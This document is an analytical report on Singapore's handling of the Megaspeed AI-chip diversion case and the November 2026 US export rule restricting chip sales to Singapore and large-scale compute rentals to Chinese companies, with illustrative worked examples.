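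Ministers spoke about the subject far more often in November 2026. The Nvidia scandal had drawn attention to Megaspeed, and on November 16 the United States announced that exports of advanced chips to Singapore and four other countries would need a license. The same day, the digital development minister, Josephine Teo, said in the United States that Singapore does not condone anyone using the country "to violate the laws of other countries". But she promised investigations only of those who violate Singapore's own laws, according to AsiaOne's *Singapore engaging US, businesses after new AI chip controls* (2026).

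A day later, the prime minister seemed to go further, promising "clear and firm" action against businesses that use Singapore to circumvent other countries' controls or that breach Singapore's own laws (Tham, 2026, *S'pore can facilitate US checks on AI chip use*). Taken literally, this covers businesses that circumvent American controls without breaking any Singapore law, and it is unclear what legal power the government would use against them. It could refuse them work passes or tax benefits, and Alice Huang's case shows that it can keep a foreigner out without a conviction.

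In Canberra on November 24, hours after the US blacklisted Megaspeed, Singapore's prime minister said, "We do not enforce America's export controls," but he did not want Singapore to be "used and abused as a conduit" for getting around them. *S’pore working with US on chip export enforcement as Megaspeed probe continues* (Wong Pei Ting, 2026) reports that the Singapore and US governments were working out a mechanism "where America can do its own enforcement".

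The policy itself changed little between March 2025 and November 2026, but ministers became much more willing to help the Americans enforce their rules.

### Which acts break Singapore law?

Bluefin Compute, an invented Singapore company, orders 200 Nvidia servers from an American manufacturer for a data center in Malaysia. The manufacturer asks where the servers will stay and who will use them. The likely results under Singapore law are inferences from the government's statements and the charges it has brought:

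| What Bluefin does | Does it break Singapore law? |
|---|---|
| Tells the manufacturer that the servers will stay in Malaysia, while planning to send them to Shenzhen | Yes, this is the kind of false statement that prosecutors treat as fraud |
| Ships the servers through Singapore and declares a false destination | Yes, as a false declaration |
| Tells the manufacturer that its customers are Malaysian, when its only customer is in Hangzhou | Very probably, if it lied to get the servers |
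| Tells the manufacturer openly that a company in Hangzhou will rent the servers | No, though the manufacturer may need a US license |
| Truthfully says the servers are for Malaysia, but a year later sells them to a buyer who takes them to China | Probably not, though it may break American or Malaysian law |

Renting chips to a Chinese customer is legal in Singapore, but lying to a supplier about the customer can be a crime. Between February 2025 and July 2026, Singapore charged four people and four companies with offenses that included fraud in the purchase of servers. Each offense carries up to 20 years in prison.

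Lying to a supplier can be a crime in Singapore, which gives American export controls some force there. When US rules push suppliers to ask more about owners, users and locations, a dishonest buyer has to tell more lies. Singapore can therefore punish some evasion of the controls while accurately saying that it doesn't enforce them.

Prosecutors still have to prove that the buyer knew the statement was false when making it. In the Bluefin example, they would need to show that the buyer already planned to send the servers to Shenzhen when it placed the order. Much of the evidence would be abroad, in the records of the manufacturer, the Malaysian data center and the Chinese recipient.

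### What the state can see of a company

A Singapore company must have at least one director who ordinarily lives there. Foreign founders without one can hire a nominee director, a local resident who holds the position on their behalf and may know little about the business.

Nominee directors have the same legal duty as other directors to act honestly and with reasonable diligence. In September 2026, a court jailed two women from Union International Consultancy, which set up Singapore companies mainly for Chinese clients, for helping a nominee breach that duty. According to the Singapore Police Force's *Director And Employee Of Corporate Service Provider Sentenced For Companies Act Offences* (2026), a director of the firm got three months and three weeks, and an employee got two months. The police summary does not mention chips, but the case shows that Singapore can punish the people who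 supply local directors as well as the directors themselves.

Megaspeed may not have met the basic requirement to have a director who lives in Singapore. If Tan Yong Pong, the only director of Megaspeed and its owner Swiftdata, really lives in Shanghai, neither company met it. A citizen with a Singapore address can easily appear to meet the requirement on paper, and the authorities have not publicly accused Tan of breaking it.

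The registrar, ACRA, sells anyone a basic company profile listing the directors, shareholders and registered address. Many companies must also file accounts, which can reveal more. The sudden growth in Megaspeed's accounts should have made an official curious. But accounts for 2024 could not appear until 2025, by which time Megaspeed had already imported many of its chips.

Singapore companies must also keep a register of controllers and give the information to ACRA. A controller is a person or company that holds more than 25 percent of the shares or votes, or has significant control in some other way. The police and other government agencies can inspect this register, but the public can't.

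The register's accuracy depends on the information companies provide. The Ministry of Home Affairs called Alice Huang a controller of Megaspeed. If it meant "controller" in the legal sense, Megaspeed should have listed her in the register. The ministry does not say whether the company did, or mention any penalty for leaving her out.

The public also cannot see the separate register of nominee shareholders, despite amendments in 2022 that the Lowy Institute says were meant to make it harder to use the financial system for fraud or money laundering. If the shareholder is an offshore company, Singapore's officials may need help from abroad to find out who is behind it.

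This matters most for a holding company like Swiftdata, which has one owner, two officers and no visible business. The public can see that Tan owns the shares, and the police can also see whom the company has declared as its controllers. But if Tan has secretly agreed to hold the shares for someone else, neither register will show it. Bank records or a witness would be more useful for uncovering such an agreement.

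According to the Lowy Institute, Singapore's government has acknowledged that matching payments to movements of physical goods remains "challenging". This is particularly hard with chips, because a company can pay for them in Singapore while the supplier ships them straight from Taiwan to Malaysia. Tham reports that Singapore accounted for 22 percent of Nvidia's revenue from chip sales in 2025, but that only 1 percent of Nvidia's chips are in use there. On those figures, roughly 95 percent of the chips sold through Singapore ended up in other countries.

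In Beijing, Singapore's prime minister said that the country has "no control, no visibility" over how buyers use chips abroad. That is a fair description of servers in a Malaysian data center, but it is less convincing as an excuse when the buyer is a Singapore company, because the police can inspect its registers, demand its records and question any of its managers who are in the country.

### How well has Singapore followed its policy?

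Singapore has a good claim to have acted independently, because its investigation of Megaspeed began before it knew that the Americans were interested in the company. Chee Wee Kiong writes in a Straits Times opinion article, *Singapore did its part in this Nvidia chips controversy* (2026), that the authorities themselves identified suspicious activity. Shanmugam mentioned an anonymous tip, and if the inquiry began with that, Chee gives the authorities slightly too much credit. But neither account suggests that Singapore acted because Washington asked it to.

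Chee also defends the decision to let Huang leave. He argues that a government that follows the rule of law can't hold someone indefinitely because a case has attracted international attention, and that Singapore never got all the evidence it had requested from abroad. This is a good defense of the police, but it doesn't explain why a company with so little visible business could buy so much hardware.

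The investigation did little to slow Megaspeed's buying in spring 2025. An investigation does not by itself stop a company from trading, and openly buying chips for a Malaysian data center was legal in Singapore.

The US government was not much faster to act than Singapore. AsiaOne's *Singapore, US agree to keep discussing Megaspeed* (2026), a Reuters report, quotes the US treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, as saying that the Treasury, the Pentagon, the State Department and the US trade representative's office had wanted to blacklist Megaspeed for months. The Commerce Department, which manages the list, had not. American critics therefore have little reason to blame Singapore for not stopping a company that their own government was still allowed to do business with.

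### The argument over neutrality

Singapore is small and depends on trade, so it has good reasons not to enforce one great power's rules against another. China is its biggest trading partner and the United States its biggest military partner, the espionage scholar Jürgen Kremb told Tatlow and Feng for *China's 'Singapore Washing' at Heart of Nvidia Scandal*. Singapore also hosts about 6,000 American companies, according to Teo, so it could not easily side with China either.

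If Singapore enforced Washington's unilateral export controls, Beijing could cite the precedent and ask it to enforce China's. China has its own export controls and, as the Manus case shows, claims authority over some companies that have left the country. Under its current policy, Singapore can give both governments the same answer.

Critics mainly argue that this policy makes Singapore attractive to people who want to hide something. In *Singapore cannot afford to let bad actors trade on its trust*, Leow (2026) calls the problem "reputation-laundering" and treats it as a recurring threat rather than a single scandal. Chong Ja Ian, a political scientist at the National University of Singapore, warns in the Milli Chronicle article that others may come to see Singapore as a gray zone for technology transfers, which could lead to restrictions.

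Kam, who works at a Singapore research institute, argues that neutrality does not protect the country, because its companies can become "unwitting conduits" for restricted chips. Kam proposes a checklist for any company whose structure hides who controls it, whether or not it is Chinese. Kam also wants Southeast Asian countries to agree on a common checklist through a regional AI working group that Singapore chairs. Otherwise, a company that found Singapore too strict could register in a neighboring country.

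This proposal is compatible with neutrality, since Singapore would be asking questions for its own purposes. A company like Megaspeed would have had to explain who was financing and directing it. The checks would slow registration, which might drive away some of the startups Singapore wants. But the government could limit the checks to companies that buy large numbers of advanced chips, and there are probably few of those.

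The US Commerce Department named Singapore as one of five countries with a "higher-than-normal risk of diversion" when it announced the new license requirement. But Senator Tom Cotton, who pressed for an investigation of Megaspeed, credited officials in Singapore and Malaysia with cracking down on smuggling.

Some analysts think neutrality is becoming harder to maintain whatever Singapore does. In *New US chip rules put pressure on Southeast Asian companies*, Okun and Viterale (2026) argue that companies in Singapore and Malaysia are finding it harder to belong to both the American and Chinese technology industries. In *Forget tariffs. New US chip rules are the bigger concern*, Chen (2026) argues that Washington is increasingly willing to act alone on advanced chips, even at its partners' expense. Singapore is subject to the new license requirement even though it cooperated with the American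 check on Megaspeed in June 2025.

### What has changed since the blacklisting

As of early December 2026, there was no public sign that Singapore had changed its investment screening, customs rules or company law in response to the blacklisting of Megaspeed. Its 2024 investment screening law covers changes in who owns or controls companies that the government has designated as critical to national security. The law does not require a new cloud company to explain its ownership before buying chips.

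Malaysia acted more visibly than Singapore by advising data centers to avoid the blacklisted companies. In Canberra, Lawrence Wong spoke about continuing to investigate Megaspeed and talking to the Americans. He added that Singapore was looking into other companies that might be using its position as a trading hub to reroute chips.

The mechanism for American enforcement is the most important change under discussion, but the two governments have not published details. On November 17, Teo and Jeffrey Kessler, the US commerce official in charge of export controls, agreed to work on practical arrangements that would let users in Singapore continue to access advanced American technology.

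Routine American inspections in Singapore would help with the chips in use there, but these are only a small part of what passes through Singapore companies' accounts. For the rest, Singapore could probably help most by sharing information about buyers, such as who their declared controllers are and who pays them. This would show American officials part of what Singapore now keeps from the public, so Singapore's government would have to decide how much confidentiality to give up.

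The prime minister told reporters in Beijing that Singapore's priority was to secure advanced chips for its own legitimate needs. Most of those chips now require an American license, which gives the United States a strong bargaining position.

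## The November 2026 rule on rented computing and chip sales to Singapore

Until November 2026, a cloud company run from Singapore could usually buy Nvidia's best chips without a US license, install them in Malaysia and rent them to Chinese companies. BIS restricted both the purchase and the rental in an interim final rule that took effect on November 19. Interim final rules take effect before the agency collects public comments.

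### Why renting was not exporting

In January 2009, BIS concluded in an advisory opinion that providing computing power over a grid or cloud is not subject to the EAR. It reaffirmed this in 2014, according to Wiley's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026), an alert from an American law firm. BIS similarly took the view that a company was not exporting a program if it kept the program on an American server and let foreigners use it over the internet, as long as they could not download it and received no code, license key or controlled technology. In both cases the customer gets the results of a computation, while the chip or program stays where it is.

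BIS adopted this position 13 years before its first controls on AI chips, and those controls made it much more important. A seller needed a license to ship 1,000 Nvidia H100 chips to Hangzhou, but a Singapore company could put the same chips in Johor and let engineers in Hangzhou use them remotely. Ordinary renting was legal, but the Singapore company had to pass the headquarters test itself and could not buy the chips on a Chinese customer's behalf. BIS had also warned against training models that could support weapons of mass destruction or military intelligence.

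### The license requirement for data centers

BIS made large-scale renting to Chinese companies a restricted use of the chips, without redefining renting as exporting. A seller now needs a license to send controlled chips to a foreign data center if it knows the center will provide more than 12,000,000 aggregate TPP to companies with their headquarters or ultimate parent in a D:5 country or Macau. The requirement also covers later shipments between foreign countries and transfers within one. BIS reviews applications case by case. Wiley concludes that BIS has narrowed its old position considerably without fully abandoning it, since renting out less than the threshold still doesn't count as exporting.

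Under the EAR, "knowledge" includes awareness of a high probability that something is true or will happen, and BIS can infer knowledge when a company deliberately avoids finding out the facts. A chip seller therefore cannot protect itself by not asking a cloud company who its customers are.

The restrictions depend on where the customer is headquartered, not where the data center is. They apply equally to a data center in Malaysia or Finland, although *Commerce moves to place new restrictions on sale of AI chips abroad* (Johnson, 2026) describes them as covering data centers in countries under US arms embargoes. The restrictions, like the headquarters test, probably don't apply within the United States, so a Chinese company may still be able to rent large numbers of chips there.

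The requirement also covers chips that a data center already has. Under the EAR, a transfer within a foreign country includes a change in who uses an item or what they use it for. An operator in Johor that takes on a large Chinese customer can therefore make a transfer without moving any servers. Morrison Foerster explains that whoever has the chips at that point needs the license, even if they had no part in the original sale. A company also cannot avoid the requirement by building the chips into a foreign-made product. The EAR normally exempt foreign products with only a small share of American content, but BIS has removed that exemption here.

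BIS exempted commercial recommender systems, such as those that choose videos on a social network or products in an online shop, because it does not see the same threat to national security in them. The exemption could matter a great deal to ByteDance and its landlord DayOne. But the same chips can run a recommender system at one time and train a language model at another, so an operator that relies on the exemption needs a way to know what its customer is running.

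### How much computing is 12,000,000 TPP?

The EAR define the total processing performance of a chip as follows:

TPP = 2 × MacTOPS × bit length

MacTOPS is how many trillion multiply-and-add steps the chip can do per second. The formula includes a 2 because each step counts as two operations. Chip makers count the same way, so in practice TPP is the advertised trillions of operations per second multiplied by the bit length of the numbers. If a chip can work at several bit lengths, the highest result counts. The calculation excludes the higher speeds that makers advertise for data that is mostly zeros.

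An H100 can do about 989.4 trillion 16-bit operations per second, and 989.4 × 16 is about 15,830. Dividing 12,000,000 by that gives about 758 chips, or 95 standard servers with eight chips each. Newer chips reach the threshold in much smaller numbers:

| Nvidia chip | TPP per chip | Chips needed to reach the threshold |
|---|---|---|
| H100 or H200 | About 15,830 | About 758 |
| B200 (Blackwell) | About 36,000 | About 333 |
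| GB300 (newer Blackwell) | About 60,000 | About 200 |

The H200 has the same TPP as the H100 because its advantage is in memory, which the formula leaves out. The GB300's TPP is high because the chip is fast at 4-bit operations. At the 8-bit and 16-bit lengths common in training, its TPP would be about 40,000, so a customer who trains models on GB300s gets less out of the allowance than the total suggests.

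The threshold is low for a leading AI developer but not trivial. The Chinese company DeepSeek reported that training its V3 model, released in December 2024, took about 2.8 million chip-hours on the H800, which has the same TPP as the H100. A company at the threshold, with 758 of these chips, could do that in about five months, but it could not keep up with developers that use tens of thousands of newer chips. The 249 GB300 racks that Megaspeed seems to have ordered for Alibaba's subsidiary Apex come to about 90 times the threshold.

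TPP measures speed, not the amount of work done. A Chinese company that rents 700 H100s for a year gets far more computing than one that rents 1,000 for a week, but only the second appears to be above the threshold.

### Linked data centers

BIS counts linked data centers together so that a cloud company cannot stay under the threshold by splitting a Chinese customer's chips among them. Morrison Foerster describes linked data centers as facilities that share resources, balance workloads and copy data over a network so that they work as one. If a company rents Chinese customers 400 H100s in Johor and another 400 on the nearby island of Batam, the total for linked sites is about 12.7 million TPP. If the sites are not linked, each has about 6.3 million and the company needs no license on this ground.

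Morrison Foerster suggests that operators with several sites consider separating the computing they provide to Chinese customers from the rest. In principle, a Chinese company could then rent 700 H100s at each of ten unconnected data centers. This would be of limited use for training one large model, because the chips have to exchange data constantly, but it would work well for running a finished model, since each site can answer its own share of users' requests. Because BIS wants to limit both training and running advanced models, this is a weakness in the rule.

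It is less clear whether several small customers should be counted separately or together. Wiley describes the threshold as applying to computing provided to "an entity", while Morrison Foerster refers to "companies". If ten unrelated Chinese startups each rent 100 H100s in the same building, none is close to the threshold, but together they exceed it, so a cautious operator would count them together.

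### Rentals that began before the rule

A data center that was already providing this much computing to Chinese companies before November 19 has 90 days, until February 17, 2027, to get a license if it wants to continue. Otherwise it may "face future export restrictions". That is a serious threat to an operator that needs new chips every year or two, but less so to one that has all the hardware it wants. New chip sales get no such grace period, except that some shipments already on their way are allowed 30 days.

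In the rule, BIS also made claims about the legal status of earlier data center projects that Chinese companies used remotely. Morrison Foerster calls these claims "significant but contestable". The projects' legal status matters because US law restricts the use and servicing of illegally exported chips, and an operator could face penalties for having bought them.

Whether the earlier controls already covered chips bought to be rented out probably depends largely on who counts as the user. Since 2023, the headquarters test has covered the end users of chips as well as their buyers. If a cloud company bought servers to fill one Chinese customer's order, BIS could argue that the customer was the real end user and that the seller needed a license all along. BIS calls the new requirement "a logical extension of existing controls", which is consistent with the old controls having come close to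 covering such deals.

Operators can reply that BIS twice told the public that computing services were not subject to the EAR. The 90-day period also supports their case, because it would be odd to apply one to services that had been illegal from the start. For ordinary rentals to a changing group of customers, the operators seem to have the better argument. Their argument is weaker for a deal like the one between Apex and Megaspeed, which came close to a purchase on the customer's behalf.

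An operator with Chinese customers must now decide whether to apply for a license. Applying would presumably mean describing its existing business to an agency that may regard some of it as illegal.

### The license requirement for Singapore

Sellers now also need a license to send controlled chips to Singapore, Malaysia, Indonesia, Thailand or Brazil, or to transfer them within those countries. The Commerce Secretary can add countries after consulting the Secretary of State or the president's national security adviser.

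Companies with their headquarters or ultimate parent in the United States are exempt if the exporter files certain reports. A supplier needs a license to sell Blackwell chips to a Japanese bank's Singapore office, but not to Microsoft's Singapore subsidiary. The exemption covers only this requirement, so if Oracle installs chips in Malaysia and rents them to a Chinese company above the threshold, the license requirement for data centers still applies.

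The change goes further than the headquarters test because only American buyers in these five countries are exempt from the license requirement. It is unclear how easily BIS will grant licenses to other buyers, and that matters more to an honest buyer in Singapore than the requirement itself.

BIS also made it harder for chip designers in some countries to have advanced chips made. Under an earlier rule, a factory that makes an advanced processor must presume that the chip is for AI in data centers, and therefore controlled, unless the designer has approval or the factory can show otherwise in one of several ways. BIS has now removed some of those ways for designers in places where AI chips need a license, which now include Singapore. A Chinese-founded chip designer that moved there may therefore have gained less than it expected.

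### The end of the AI Diffusion Rule

In the same document, BIS formally repealed most of the AI Diffusion Rule, which it had declined to enforce since May 2025. The repeal removed the worldwide license requirement for advanced chips and the planned control on model weights, the numbers that make up a trained AI model. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* (2025) had introduced that control for certain advanced models that their developers keep private.

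BIS kept the headquarters test, which it had merged into the worldwide requirement, after the repeal. It now states explicitly that a license is required for Chinese-headquartered companies and their subsidiaries. BIS also kept the worldwide scope of its rule on chips made abroad with American technology, according to Morrison Foerster. This scope matters because Nvidia has its best chips made in Taiwan.

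### Three buyers

Suppose a startup has moved from Hangzhou to Singapore, and its founders live there, run the company from there and own all the shares. Before November 2026, a supplier could sell it 50 H100 servers for a data center in Singapore without a license. Now the supplier needs one, as it would for any other Singapore company. If the startup puts the servers in Japan instead, the supplier apparently needs no license, because Japan is not one of the five countries and the startup is not Chinese under the headquarters test.

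The startup can still rent any number of chips. Its use doesn't count toward the threshold, so a cloud company can offer it 2,000 H100s more easily than it can a competitor in Hangzhou. But if the startup has a Chinese subsidiary whose engineers do the training, BIS could treat the computing as going to a company headquartered in China. A careful cloud company would ask about this before signing a large contract.

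Bluefin Compute, the invented Singapore cloud company, orders 200 Nvidia servers for Malaysia. If the servers hold 1,600 H100s, their total is about 25 million TPP. Bluefin's supplier needs a license because the chips are going to Malaysia, whoever the customers are. If Bluefin plans to rent all the chips to a company in Hangzhou, the supplier also needs a license because of that customer. If it rents 700 to the Hangzhou company and 900 to an Indonesian bank, the supplier needs a license only because the chips are going to Malaysia. But if the Hangzhou company later asks for another 100 chips, Bluefin itself will need a license before it agrees.

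The third buyer is a Chinese group's subsidiary in Singapore, such as Apex before BIS blacklisted it. Little has changed for its chip purchases since 2023, but it can no longer rent computing freely. It is treated like its parent in Hangzhou, so its Singapore address no longer helps it buy chips or rent computing.

| Buyer | Buying controlled chips for Singapore | Renting more than 12,000,000 TPP there |
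|---|---|---|
| Relocated startup with no Chinese parent | No license before; license now | No license before or now |
| Singapore cloud company with Chinese customers | Usually no license before; license now | As the provider: usually no license before; license now |
| Chinese group's subsidiary | License before and now | Usually no license before; the provider needs one now |

Licensed renting may still be the best option for a large Chinese group, at least on paper. BIS reviews applications for data centers case by case, while a Chinese subsidiary that wants to own chips in Singapore faces a presumption of denial.

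### What a Singapore headquarters is still worth

The rule has removed most of the chip-buying advantage that Bloomberg described in 2024. A relocated startup still has that advantage in countries such as Japan, at least until the Commerce Secretary adds them to the list.

The November 2026 rule makes a real move to Singapore more valuable for companies that rent chips. Until then, a Hangzhou startup and a Singapore startup could rent the same chips on much the same terms, so a company that rented had little reason to move its headquarters. The location of its headquarters now matters if it needs more than a few hundred advanced chips. Most small startups need far fewer, so the rule changes little for them.

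For a founder who wants to own chips, the United States has become more attractive than Singapore. A company that moved from Shenzhen to Los Angeles and really has its headquarters there can put controlled chips in a Singapore data center without a license, while one that moved from Shenzhen to Singapore needs a license to do the same.

Cloud companies lose the most under the rule. Being in Singapore let them buy chips that their Chinese customers could not, and BIS has now restricted both those purchases and the renting of computing to Chinese companies. They can still serve customers from elsewhere, rent small amounts of computing to Chinese companies and apply for licenses. But a company like Megaspeed, whose clients are mostly Chinese and include one very large one, would have to find a different business.

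### Arguments over the rule

Supporters see the rule as overdue. John Moolenaar, chairman of the Select Committee on the CCP, says in the committee's *Commerce Rule Closes Loophole China Was Exploiting* (2026) that China has exploited such gaps "for years". The basic argument is strong. If the United States restricts chip exports because of what buyers can do with the chips, it makes little sense to let the same buyers use them over a network.

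The choice of countries is easier to criticize. Bureaucracy Times' *Washington Tightens AI Chip Controls in Five Countries, but Enforcement Questions Remain* (2026) objects that BIS has not published evidence for each of the five countries, and points out that being a center for trade or electronics does not show that a country tolerates smuggling. At least some of the reasons for including the four Southeast Asian countries are easy to guess, since Megaspeed had companies, servers or plans for servers in all of them, but the inclusion of Brazil is harder to explain.

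The same article raises the question of whether new license requirements will achieve more than better enforcement of the old ones. This is a good question because rented computing is even harder to police than shipments. When an engineer in Hangzhou logs in to a server in Johor, no goods cross a border for customs officers to inspect. A Chinese company could also rent through a front company in Singapore, and the confidential ownership registers that once helped hide chip buyers could now hide renters.

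BIS requires data centers and chip sellers to check who owns their customers, and it can cut off chips to those that don't. It also threatens countries that tolerate evasion with import restrictions, tighter chip controls and a lower status in the export control system. These threats may work better than inspections, because a data center operator knows who pays it and has a lot to lose.

These checks cost money, and much of the cost falls on companies with no connection to China. A Thai university that wants a few servers with controlled chips now has to wait while its supplier applies for a license. The threshold exempts small rentals from the data center requirement, but an operator has to know how much its Chinese customers use in total to be sure it is below the limit. Morrison Foerster advises companies to comment on the threshold and the method of adding up sites by January 19, 2027.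 The deadline for existing rentals is about a month later, so BIS has little time to change anything that affects those rentals.

Critics also object to how the government made the rule. Johnson reports that BIS issued the 132-page document without prior notice or public comment. A 2018 export control law allows this, though agencies often reserve the shortcut for emergencies. More unusually, BIS announced in *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026) that the rule was "written by and at the direction of" the Treasury and the National Security Council. ("Super Intelligence" is the Trump administration's official term for AI.) Stan (2026), in *US curbs China's remote access to AI chips in overseas data centres*, quotes a fellow at the Council on Foreign Relations, an American think tank: "I have never seen a BIS rule that was not written by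 BIS."

In the statement, BIS seems to be trying to distance itself from the rule. The Treasury and the Commerce Department, to which BIS belongs, had already disagreed over blacklisting Megaspeed. But BIS still has to decide on the license applications and answer companies' questions about the text. If its officials are less enthusiastic about the rule than the Treasury's, they could apply it more leniently than the text suggests.

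Singapore has responded cautiously. A government spokesperson called the country "a trusted international business hub" (Ang, 2026, *Singapore defends status as a 'trusted business hub'*). Singapore's own companies would benefit most if the government's talks with American officials led to quick licenses for buyers that can show who owns them and who uses their chips.
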